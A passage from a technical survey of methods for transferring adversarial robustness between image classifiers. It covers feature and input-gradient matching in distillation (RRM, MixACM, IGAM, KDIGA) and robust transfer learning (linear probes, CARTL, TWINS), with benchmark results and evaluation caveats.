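The clean teacher raised clean accuracy by about half a point with almost no loss of robustness, a far smaller shift than B-MTARD's. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's automatic balancing to joint distillation, clean accuracy rose to 86.77% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 47.14%. With a student of 21 million parameters, joint distillation was 1.2 points more accurate than IBD on clean images and within 0.2 points of it under AutoAttack. With a student of one million parameters, its clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher than IBD's, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.7 points lower, at 43.55% against 44.29%. Training with the extra teacher also took about one and a half times as long.

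## Experiments that align features or input gradients

Adversarial distillation works well largely because it attacks the student during training, but those attacks also make it slow. The methods below train on clean or blended images and never attack the student. A student can match a robust teacher's outputs on clean images and still rely on fragile inputs, so these methods also use the teacher's internal features or input gradients.

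### A training set rebuilt from robust features

The "robustified" training set of Ilyas and colleagues changes the pictures and leaves the training procedure alone. For each training image x, gradient descent looks for a new image $x_r$ that produces the same features in an adversarially trained network:

$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here g is the output of the network's last layer before the classifier. The search starts from another training image, picked at random regardless of class, and the resulting image gets the label of x. If x shows a dog and the starting image shows a ship, the search changes the ship image to move the robust network's features towards the dog's, leaving patterns that don't affect those features unchanged. Because the starting images are random, these leftover patterns carry no information about the label on average, so using them would help little in ordinary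 training.

A network of any architecture can train on the new images, but this transfers little robustness. Vaishnavi and colleagues built one such set from a robust VGG11 and another from a robust ResNet18, using 1,000 steps per image, and trained a ResNet50 on each. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the ResNet50s' robust accuracy was again only 1.10% and 1.22%. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute the failure to non-robust features remaining in the new images.

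### Robust Representation Matching

Their own method, Robust Representation Matching (RRM), skips the rebuilt images and puts the teacher's features straight into the student's loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda\,\ell\big(S(x),y\big)+L_R\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

$g_S$ and $g_T$ give the penultimate features of the student and teacher, and $L_R$ measures how far apart those features are. On CIFAR-10, $L_R$ uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their magnitude. All the training images are clean. The student learns its own final classification layer from the true labels, and if λ were zero, that layer would receive no gradient. Robust accuracy hardly changed for λ between 0.00005 and 0.01. Above that range, training on the labels moved the student away from the robust features, and below it, the student classified even clean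 images badly.

The two feature lists must have the same length. VGG11 and ResNet18 both produce 512 features on CIFAR-10, but ResNet50 produces 2,048. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore added one fully connected layer to ResNet50 to reduce the 2,048 features to 512, and changed nothing else.

The teacher's 512 features vary between images of the same class even when its ten output probabilities barely change, so matching the features constrains the student more on each image than matching the probabilities. The table gives results for a ResNet50 student on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 1.0.

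| How the ResNet50 trained | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct adversarial training | none | 82.97% | 48.49% |
| Robustified training set | VGG11 | 74.61% | 1.10% |
| Robustified training set | ResNet18 | 80.47% | 1.22% |
| Output matching on clean images | VGG11 | 80.12% | 20.89% |
| Output matching on clean images | ResNet18 | 83.72% | 2.83% |
| RRM | VGG11 | 78.53% | 47.24% |
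| RRM | ResNet18 | 80.80% | 46.18% |

RRM comes within about two points of direct adversarial training in robust accuracy, but has lower clean accuracy. It can also produce a student more robust than its teacher. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a VGG11 teacher with 44.11% robust accuracy produced a ResNet50 student with 49.30%, even though the student faced a longer attack. The student's clean accuracy was 76.17%, compared with 85.50% for a directly trained ResNet50.

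All these figures come from just one of AutoAttack's attacks, self-adjusting PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The full set of attacks would probably lower them by a few points.

### Where RRM fails

In the experiments above, the teacher was always simpler than the student. When Vaishnavi and colleagues made the ResNet50 the teacher, the simpler students were much less robust than they could have been without a teacher.

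| Student, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | RRM from a ResNet50 | Direct adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 23.74% | 46.08% |
| VGG19 | 28.03% | 45.52% |
| ResNet18 | 40.56% | 48.99% |
| ResNet50 | 47.54% | 48.65% |

The same thing happened on Restricted-ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in nine broad classes. AlexNet, an early and simple design, reached 51.72% with a ResNet50 teacher and 75.24% when trained directly (ℓ2, budget 3.0). Even transfer in the favourable direction, from AlexNet to a ResNet50, worked less well there, reaching 67.90% against 84.36% for direct training.

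Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simple networks have trouble learning the features a complex teacher uses. VGG11 can be robust, reaching 46.08% when trained directly, so the difficulty must lie in copying this particular teacher. But the CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and design. Both weak students are VGG networks, while the two better ones are ResNets like the teacher, with residual connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) found more shared invariances (image changes that leave both networks' features the same) among networks with residual connections than among networks without them. The better students' similarity in design to the teacher could therefore explain part of their advantage.

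### MixACM

*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matches a student network's features to those of a robust teacher at several depths. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and a channel is the map of one filter's responses. Adversarial examples often activate channels that clean images rarely activate, and adversarial training reduces this difference. MixACM therefore trains the student to match which channels the teacher activates, and how strongly.

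After each block of layers i, the method takes the highest response in every channel. This gives a list $a_i$ with one number per channel. It scales each list to length one and compares the teacher's with the student's:

$$L_{\text{acm}}=\sum_i\left\|\frac{a_i^T}{\|a_i^T\|_2}-\frac{a_i^S}{\|a_i^S\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

If a teacher's three channels peak at 3, 4 and 0 and a student's at 6, 8 and 0, both lists normalize to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the loss is zero, because only the relative strength of the channels counts. If the networks have different numbers of channels, pooling adjusts the length of one list. For example, it can halve a list by keeping the larger number in each neighbouring pair. The order of channels in a network is arbitrary, but a student trained from scratch can learn an order that matches the teacher's.

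The training images are blends of two pictures, a technique called mixup:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$$

The label is a blend in the same proportions, so a picture might be 70% cat and 30% truck. The blends show the student how the teacher responds between the training images, and a theoretical argument links the loss on them to the loss under attack. The full objective adds the channel term to ordinary distillation:

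$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{mix}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{KL}}+\beta\,L_{\text{acm}}$$

$L_{\text{mix}}$ is the loss on the blended labels, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the mismatch with the teacher's soft labels. Awais and colleagues set α to 0.95 and β to 5,000.

The main student on CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and a width factor of 10. It reached 90.76% clean accuracy and 53.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞. In the same comparison, the same architecture reached 87.14% and 44.04% with plain adversarial training, and 84.92% and 53.08% with TRADES. The student is therefore about as robust as the TRADES network and almost six points more accurate on clean images. The most robust competitor, which also perturbs the weights during training, reached 56.17% under AutoAttack.

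Ablations show that the method depends on its channel term. Under PGD with 100 steps, the full method kept 56.65% accuracy, the channel term alone 48.38% and soft labels alone 0.21%. Accuracy also varied with the depth of the matched block, from 33.13% when matching only the last block to 39.37% when matching only the middle one.

On ImageNet, a ResNet50 student trained with MixACM from an adversarially trained ResNet50 teacher reached 59.64% clean accuracy and 31.39% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The fast form of adversarial training that reuses gradients gave 60.21% and 31.82%. Adding random changes such as rotations to the training images raised the MixACM student's results to 62.05% and 33.63%. Awais and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on ImageNet.

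MixACM still works when the student is moderately smaller than the teacher. A WideResNet-16-10, about half the size of its teacher, reached 43.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.51% for the same network with direct adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 22.02% and 21.94%. But a WideResNet-10-1 with 0.21% of the teacher's parameters reached only 1.15% under PGD-20, compared with 38.85% with direct adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was almost the same with either method. The teacher and student belong to the same architecture family, so a large enough gap in size can by itself make feature matching fail to transfer robustness.

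These experiments also suggest roughly how much AutoAttack might lower the RRM figures. Under the cross-entropy PGD that Vaishnavi and colleagues used, the half-sized MixACM students were 47.31% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 27.96% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack lowered these figures by 3.7 and 5.9 points. For adversarially trained networks the drop was 2.8 points on both datasets, so testing with PGD alone slightly favours feature matching.

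### Do robust networks of different designs learn similar features?

Matching features across architectures makes most sense if robust networks of different designs tend to learn similar features anyway. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that they do.

A common way to compare two networks is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Run the same pictures through both, store the features in matrices A and B with one row per picture, and subtract the average from each column. Then

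$$\text{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when features in one network rise and fall with features in the other. Among nine architectures with ordinary ImageNet training, it averaged 0.67.

Jones's explanation of the work, *a better index of similarity*, shows why that number can mislead. If one network has a neuron that detects cat ears and another has one that detects cat tails, the two neurons look alike because photographs with ears usually have tails too. The remedy is to compare the networks on images made by the same search that produces robustified training images. Starting from a toucan, the search adds only what the first network uses to represent a cat photograph. The result is a toucan with cat ears, to which the tail neuron doesn't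 respond. On such "inverted" images, the similarity between ordinary networks was much lower, but it rose as the networks became more robust, whatever their architecture.

The example of ears and tails also shows a weakness of RRM. On clean photographs, a student feature that responds to tails can match a teacher feature that responds to ears, and an attacker may find the tail easier to disturb. The linear example has the same ambiguity, although matching 512 features at once reduces it more than matching ten outputs does.

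Several other studies are consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet models of different architectures and found an average similarity of 0.69 by its measure. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarial training makes networks more alike even when their learning schemes differ. According to Nanda and colleagues, networks usually share fewer invariances in their later layers, but adversarially trained ones share more there. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that attacks made on slightly robust convolutional networks transfer to every network they tested, including transformers, which suggests overlapping features.

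The features of robust and ordinary networks, by contrast, differ greatly. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether training was adversarial, and found very low CKA between them. A feature-matching student therefore has to learn features quite unlike those it would get from ordinary training.

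*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) is the most thorough re-test of whether features converge as networks become more robust. It used four similarity measures and three datasets, and the results were mixed. On the full ImageNet, features grew more alike with robustness under all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the trend was consistent for inverted images but not for ordinary test images. Convergence is therefore least certain on CIFAR-10, where researchers have run most of the transfer experiments.

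Klabunde and colleagues also found that robust networks disagree about an image's class more often than ordinary ones do. When they kept the features and trained new final layers on clean images, the networks agreed more often than the original networks had, so much of the disagreement came from the final layers. This supports RRM's choice to match features and let the student learn its own final layer. However, the networks lost some clean accuracy and some robustness with the new layers.

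### Matching input gradients across tasks

Input gradients have the same shape in every network that takes the same images, so they are a natural target for matching when architectures differ. Matching them would also fix the fragile student in the linear example, because the gradient of a linear model's output is its weights, and matching it would give the student the teacher's weights.

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, started from the observation that the input gradients of robust networks loosely resemble the object in the picture, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Their method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), can use a teacher from another task. It first adapts the robust teacher to the target task by linear probing on clean images, then freezes it. The student then trains on clean images with the loss

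$$\ell\big(S(x),y\big)+\lambda_1\big[\log D(J_T)+\log\big(1-D(J_S)\big)\big]+\lambda_2\|J_S-J_T\|_2^2$$

where $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the input gradients of the student's and the teacher's loss. D is a discriminator, a third network that estimates the probability that a gradient came from the teacher. It trains to tell the two apart while the student trains to fool it. The last term compares the gradients number by number.

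If the teacher takes images of a different size, IGAM resizes each image before giving it to the teacher and uses the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to the original pixels. For a teacher trained on MNIST digits, Chan and colleagues averaged the three colour channels of each CIFAR-10 image and cropped it to 28 by 28 pixels. Their other teacher was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The student was always a large WideResNet. The attacks below can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (an ℓ∞ bound).

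| Network, tested on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct adversarial training | 87.25% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet teacher, new last layer | 77.2% | 33.9% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| IGAM student, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| IGAM student, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| MNIST teacher, new last layer | 33.4% | 0.44% | 0.12% | – |
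| IGAM student of the MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 43.5% | – |

The interpolation result is impressive. The student comes within about two points of direct adversarial training, and it far exceeds its own teacher.

Other rows warrant more caution. Robust accuracy should level off as an attack takes more steps, as it does for the adversarially trained network, but with the learned filter it was still falling at 100 steps. The student of the MNIST teacher lost 13 points between 10 and 20 steps, and its results stop at 20. In a version that pads the images at random, accuracy was 35.8% under a one-step attack and 37.6% under 100-step PGD. Higher accuracy under the stronger attack is a classic sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack didn't exist yet, so the true robustness of these students remains uncertain.

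With a CIFAR-10 teacher and CIFAR-100 as the target, IGAM reached 62.39% clean accuracy and 21.74% accuracy under PGD-20. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 3.9% without the discriminator and to 16.0% without the term that compares gradients element by element. MixACM can also transfer robustness across tasks if it drops the soft labels. With a teacher trained on downsampled ImageNet images, it reached 65.69% clean and 24.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.40% and 23.50% for direct adversarial training.

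### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, kept the task fixed and dropped the discriminator. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds a single term to ordinary distillation on clean images:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(S(x),y)-\nabla_x\ell(T(x),y)\big\|_2$$

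In a small-scale test on CIFAR-10 by Shao and colleagues, gradient alignment gave a MobileNetV2 student of a TRADES-trained WideResNet 17.81% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Output matching alone gave 5.97%, and ARD, which takes more compute, gave 20.73%. Adding gradient alignment to ARD raised this to as much as 27.50%. The small gap between gradient alignment and ARD understates ARD's advantage, because every method put half the weight on the true labels, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that ARD does better without them. Goldblum and colleagues reached about 50% using ARD without true labels, with the same kind of teacher and student.

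In the ImageNet experiments, the teacher and student architectures differ more. A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others, while a convolutional network combines information within small neighbourhoods. Shao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to teach a pre-trained ViT-S/16, and ordinary transformers to teach a small ResNet18. The attack budgets are ℓ∞ limits on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3/255, well below the usual 4/255. Each result under attack comes from 1,000 test images.

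| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.005 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 (teacher) | 63.1% | 57.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| ViT-S/16, ordinary training | 77.6% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| ViT-S/16 taught by the robust ResNet50 | 77.7% | 33.5% | 32.6% | 13.4% |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 68.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18 taught by the robust ResNet50 | 54.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% | 19.1% |
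| ResNet18 taught by the ordinary ViT-S/16 | 60.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 10.1% |

The transformer gained robustness from a convolutional teacher without losing any clean accuracy. The gain depends heavily on the attack. At a perturbation size of 0.005, the student's accuracy was 33.5% under PGD and 13.4% under AutoAttack, the latter being 38% of the teacher's score. At 0.01, which is still only 2.6/255, the student's accuracy fell to 1.1%, while the teacher's was 30.0%.

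Such percentages are rough because the teacher's own AutoAttack results look strange. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, the teacher's accuracy was 61.9% under PGD but only 47.5% under AutoAttack. This drop is surprising because the teacher was trained against perturbations almost sixteen times larger.

A gradient describes the loss only near one image, so gradient matching should protect best against small changes. Consistent with this, the ResNet18 student under AutoAttack kept 97% of the robust ResNet50's accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.001, 75% at 0.003, 55% at 0.005 and 13% at 0.01. Measurements on the CIFAR-10 students help explain the decline. KDIGA and ARD brought the student's gradients about equally close to the teacher's, but the loss was less linear within the budget with KDIGA.

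### Robust students of fragile teachers

In the last row of the table, the student is more robust than its teacher. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet18 taught by an ordinary ViT-S/16 had 25.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.003, compared with 6.0% for its teacher, and 10.1% at 0.005, compared with 0.5%. The student cannot have inherited robustness that its teacher lacked. Two larger transformers gave similar results. Shao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a fourth transformer, DeiT-S/16, but its teacher figures are hard to believe because its accuracy at the smallest budget was 48.9% under PGD and 0.4% under AutoAttack.

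The likeliest explanation is that matching gradients keeps the student's own gradients small. Write $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the two input gradients. Then

$$\|g_S\|\le\|g_T\|+\|g_S-g_T\|$$

Training shrinks the last term, so the student's gradient cannot be much larger than the teacher's. A small change δ to the input raises the student's loss by roughly $g_S\cdot\delta$, so a smaller gradient weakens small attacks. For this to help, the teacher's gradient only needs to be smaller than the one the student would develop alone. Chan and colleagues mention older defences that penalise the size of input gradients directly, without a teacher.

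This account is consistent with the results for the student of the ordinary ViT, which lost 8.7 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training and kept only 0.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.01. It would also explain why IGAM's student reached 43.5% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 although its MNIST teacher, which kept 0.12% accuracy there under attack, could hardly have passed on that robustness. The experiments lack a student trained with a plain penalty on gradient size, which would show how much the teacher contributes.

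For now, comparing the two ResNet18 students gives a rough estimate of how much the teacher's robustness matters. Replacing the ordinary ViT teacher with the robust ResNet50 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.0% to 31.9% at a perturbation limit of 0.003, and from 10.1% to 19.1% at 0.005. These gains of about seven and nine points may reflect differences in the teachers' designs as well as in their robustness.

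## Experiments that reuse a robust network on a new task

Engineers who need a classifier for a new task often take a network already trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and train the result on their own images, so they don't have to learn features from scratch. If the original network was robust, the new classifier may inherit some of that robustness, and fine-tuning on adversarial examples can add more. Robust accuracy alone doesn't separate the two contributions, so interpreting it requires knowing whether the fine-tuning used clean or adversarial images.

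### Which layers hold the robustness

*Adversarially robust transfer learning*, by several of the researchers behind *Adversarial Training for Free!*, began with experiments that kept the task the same. The researchers divided the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, keeping the other 16 frozen. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three and so on, and did the same with a robust CIFAR-100 network.

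Retraining only the final blocks did not reduce robustness. Retraining just the classification layer and the normalization step before it even raised accuracy under PGD-20 slightly above the original network's. As more blocks were retrained, this accuracy dropped suddenly. Most of the robustness is therefore in the features below the last few blocks, and training those layers on clean images destroys it.

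### A new last layer on frozen features

The researchers then froze the feature extractor of a robust network and trained a new last layer on clean images from a different task. The table compares these linear probes with networks adversarially trained on that task.

| Source and target | Budget (ℓ∞) | Probe, clean | Probe, PGD-20 | Direct adversarial training, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
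| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

The probes reached between 39% and 51% of the robust accuracy of direct adversarial training, without using any adversarial examples from the target task. Probes on ordinary networks had at most 0.05%. The gap to direct training would be smaller with few target images, because adversarial training needs a lot of data.

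Robustness transferred better between similar tasks. The researchers split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and trained a robust network on one of them. A probe for the same 50 classes had 25.16% robust accuracy, and a probe for the other 50 had 15.86%. The researchers treat the average, 20.51%, as comparable to the 22.76% of a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes, but each probe only had to choose among 50 classes, which is easier.

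A linear classifier on the ImageNet features could fit only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images, so the researchers tried classifiers with up to five hidden layers. One hidden layer was enough to fit every training image, but it did not improve clean test accuracy. But accuracy under PGD-20 rose as they added layers.

PGD-20 accuracy also rose with more layers on the features of an ordinary network, which had no robustness to transfer. It went from 0.00% with no hidden layers to 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. The researchers suspected gradient masking, since a classifier that fits its training data perfectly makes predictions with near-total confidence. They switched to a loss from Carlini and Wagner that is computed on the logits and avoids the problem. Accuracy on the ordinary features fell to 0.00%, but accuracy on the robust features held up regardless of the number of layers,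 so that robustness did come from the features.

### Limiting how far the features drift

Freezing the robust features lowers clean accuracy. A probe from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 reached 83.05% on clean images with an ordinary source network and only 72.05% with a robust one. Fine-tuning every layer would adapt the features to the new task but destroy their robustness. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* proposes a compromise, in which all layers can change but the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the old features:

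$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\ell\big(w\cdot g_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the feature extractor, $\theta_0$ its original robust weights and w the new last layer. Training uses only clean images. The loss resembles that of Robust Representation Matching, except that the teacher is the same network with its original weights. Training changes only the last layer at first, then all layers. The table shows the results of transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at different values of λ.

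| Penalty λ | Clean | PGD-20, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |

At λ = 0.005, the network is as robust as the frozen version and seven points more accurate on clean images. Lowering λ further adds another seven points of clean accuracy but reduces robust accuracy by 13 points. At λ = 0.1, robust accuracy is slightly higher than with freezing. The researchers attribute this partly to the higher clean accuracy, since a network can't reliably classify an attacked image if it gets the clean one wrong.

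### Retraining several layers on clean images

In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) moved a robust wide residual network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and retrained its last four, six or eight blocks. They also fine-tuned on clean images only, so any robustness is inherited from the original network. They found that choosing which layers to retrain gives a better trade-off than the drift penalty.

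Their own method, CARTL, adds two things to this plain fine-tuning. The first applies while the source network is still in adversarial training: a penalty on the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its adversarial version, measured at the layer where the frozen part will end. The second applies during fine-tuning and limits how much the retrained layers can amplify whatever difference remains. A function f has Lipschitz constant Λ if

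$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le\Lambda\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so eight layers that can each double a difference could together enlarge it 256 times. For a layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value σ(W). CARTL replaces W with βW/σ(W), which brings the constant down to β, a number no greater than 1.

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD with 100 steps at 8/255.

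| Retrained blocks | Plain fine-tuning | With the Lipschitz limit | Full CARTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.22% / 25.23% | 83.72% / 26.29% | 85.51% / 28.47% |
| 6 | 86.92% / 25.38% | 86.87% / 27.95% | 87.79% / 30.94% |
| 8 | 90.82% / 18.54% | 90.92% / 29.97% | 91.30% / 29.34% |

Even plain fine-tuning of eight blocks kept 18.54% robust accuracy at about 91% clean accuracy, whereas robustness was close to zero when Chen and colleagues tuned the drift penalty to reach similar clean accuracy. The drift penalty also produced the least robust network on four other pairs of tasks. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to a German traffic sign dataset, its robust accuracy was 15.85%, compared with 30.25% for plain fine-tuning and 47.34% for CARTL. Freezing the early layers seems to protect robustness better than letting every layer change slightly.

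With eight retrained blocks, the Lipschitz limit accounts for the whole gain. This is convenient because the limit works with any robust source network, while the feature penalty requires the person training the source to know in advance how many layers later users will retrain. However, a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee robustness. Shrinking all of a network's logits by the same factor lowers the constant without changing the network's decisions, so the limit helps only if the gaps between the logits shrink less than the constant does. Chen and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on these networks.

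They also found that "freezing" a layer can leave part of it free to change. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=a\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

Training adjusts a and b by gradient descent. During training, the layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of them for later use. Unless an engineer turns this off, the averages keep changing with the new data even when every weight is frozen. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was reused on pictures of house numbers, keeping the old averages in the frozen layers raised robust accuracy from 3.88% to 9.22%. Freezing a and b in the retrained layers as well raised it to 11.52%. Together, the two changes lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point.

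### Adversarial fine-tuning from a robust start

All the networks above learned their new task from clean images. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a wide residual network on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned all its layers on adversarial CIFAR images for five epochs (passes through the training set). Robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% for adversarial training from scratch. Clean accuracy was almost the same either way.

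An outside evaluator later attacked the CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 test images, which lowered its accuracy to 52.9%. That is still above the 45.8% of the network trained from scratch, although the 45.8% was measured under the weaker attack.

The gain did not depend on pretraining on the same kinds of object. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the procedure with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. They also froze the features and trained just the last layer on adversarial examples, which gave 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than adversarially training a whole network from scratch. So features that were never adapted to CIFAR-10 were enough to reach most of the 57.4%.

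This is about twice the 22.66% that the clean-image probe from ImageNet reached, even though the attack budget was larger. Training the last layer on adversarial examples probably explains part of the difference. The source networks also differed in design, image size and adversarial training budget.

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much the starting weights matter on harder tasks. They adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet50 from three sets of starting weights on Caltech-256 (257 object categories), CUB200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 dog breeds). Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under 10 steps of PGD at 8/255.

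| Starting weights | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.99% / 31.78% | 12.38% / 3.73% | 7.27% / 3.59% |
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 64.66% / 39.86% | 53.30% / 19.68% | 41.99% / 13.32% |
| Adversarial ImageNet training | 75.90% / 48.37% | 65.74% / 26.60% | 60.09% / 19.80% |

On the bird and dog images, adversarial training from scratch failed almost completely. Starting from a robust network instead of an ordinary one raised robust accuracy by six to nine points and clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points.

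Liu and colleagues then looked for ways to keep more of the original robustness during adversarial fine-tuning. The drift penalty did not help on CIFAR-10, and on Caltech-256 it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robustness. They suggest the penalty makes it harder for the network to learn the new task. Their alternative keeps only the batch-normalization averages.

TWINS trains two copies of the network that share all their weights except those in the batch-normalization layers. One copy normalizes with the averages from the robust source network, and the other with those of the current batch. At each step, the training loop generates adversarial examples against the second copy, sends half of them through each copy, adds the two losses and updates the shared weights. Only the second copy is used after training, so the finished network is no larger than the original.

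Averaged over the two CIFAR datasets and the three above, TWINS improved on ordinary adversarial fine-tuning by 2.18 points in clean accuracy and 1.21 points under AutoAttack at 8/255. When Liu and colleagues used TRADES as the training method, the gains were 1.46 and 0.69 points. Results varied by dataset, with AutoAttack accuracy rising by 3.26 points on CIFAR-100 but falling by 0.49 on CUB200.

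When Liu and colleagues replaced the source network's means and standard deviations in TWINS with 0 and 1, the results got worse, which shows that the original values carry useful information. On some datasets, though, this version still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, so part of the benefit does not depend on those values. Liu and colleagues explain that keeping the values fixed leads to larger and steadier gradients, which reduce robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 2.43 points between its best epoch and its last with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, and by 0.83 points with TWINS.

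### How much is inherited and how much is added

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same robust network once on clean images and once on adversarial ones, to separate inherited robustness from robustness gained during fine-tuning. Any robustness left after clean fine-tuning must be inherited. They also fine-tuned an ordinary network on adversarial images. The table gives their results for Swin, a transformer that processes images at several scales, against a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255.

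| Target and method | Robust source, clean fine-tuning | Robust source, adversarial fine-tuning | Ordinary source, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last layer only | 21.91% | 37.30% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10, all layers | 0.92% | 59.12% | 51.79% |
| Caltech-256, last layer only | 47.10% | 54.47% | 0.60% |
| Caltech-256, all layers | 0.16% | 49.13% | 34.77% |

Linear probing preserves robustness best. On Caltech-256, a linear probe trained on clean images was almost as robust as a network fully fine-tuned on adversarial images. Training the probe on adversarial images raised its robustness by only seven points. The network fully fine-tuned on clean images kept almost no robustness, and Hua and colleagues attribute 99% of the adversarially fine-tuned network's robustness to the adversarial fine-tuning.

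The robust start helped more than that percentage suggests. In the last column, the same adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary network reached only 34.77%, so starting from a robust network added 14 points on Caltech-256 and seven on CIFAR-10. Adversarial fine-tuning can build on a robust network's features even when clean fine-tuning would destroy its robustness.

Fine-tuning on clean images can greatly reduce robustness even when it makes only small changes to a network. Hua and colleagues tested adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a network whose original weights stay frozen. After clean fine-tuning, the Swin network with adapters had 4.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.90% on Caltech-256, far below the linear probes. Freezing the original weights is therefore not enough to preserve robustness if new modules change the features passed between layers.

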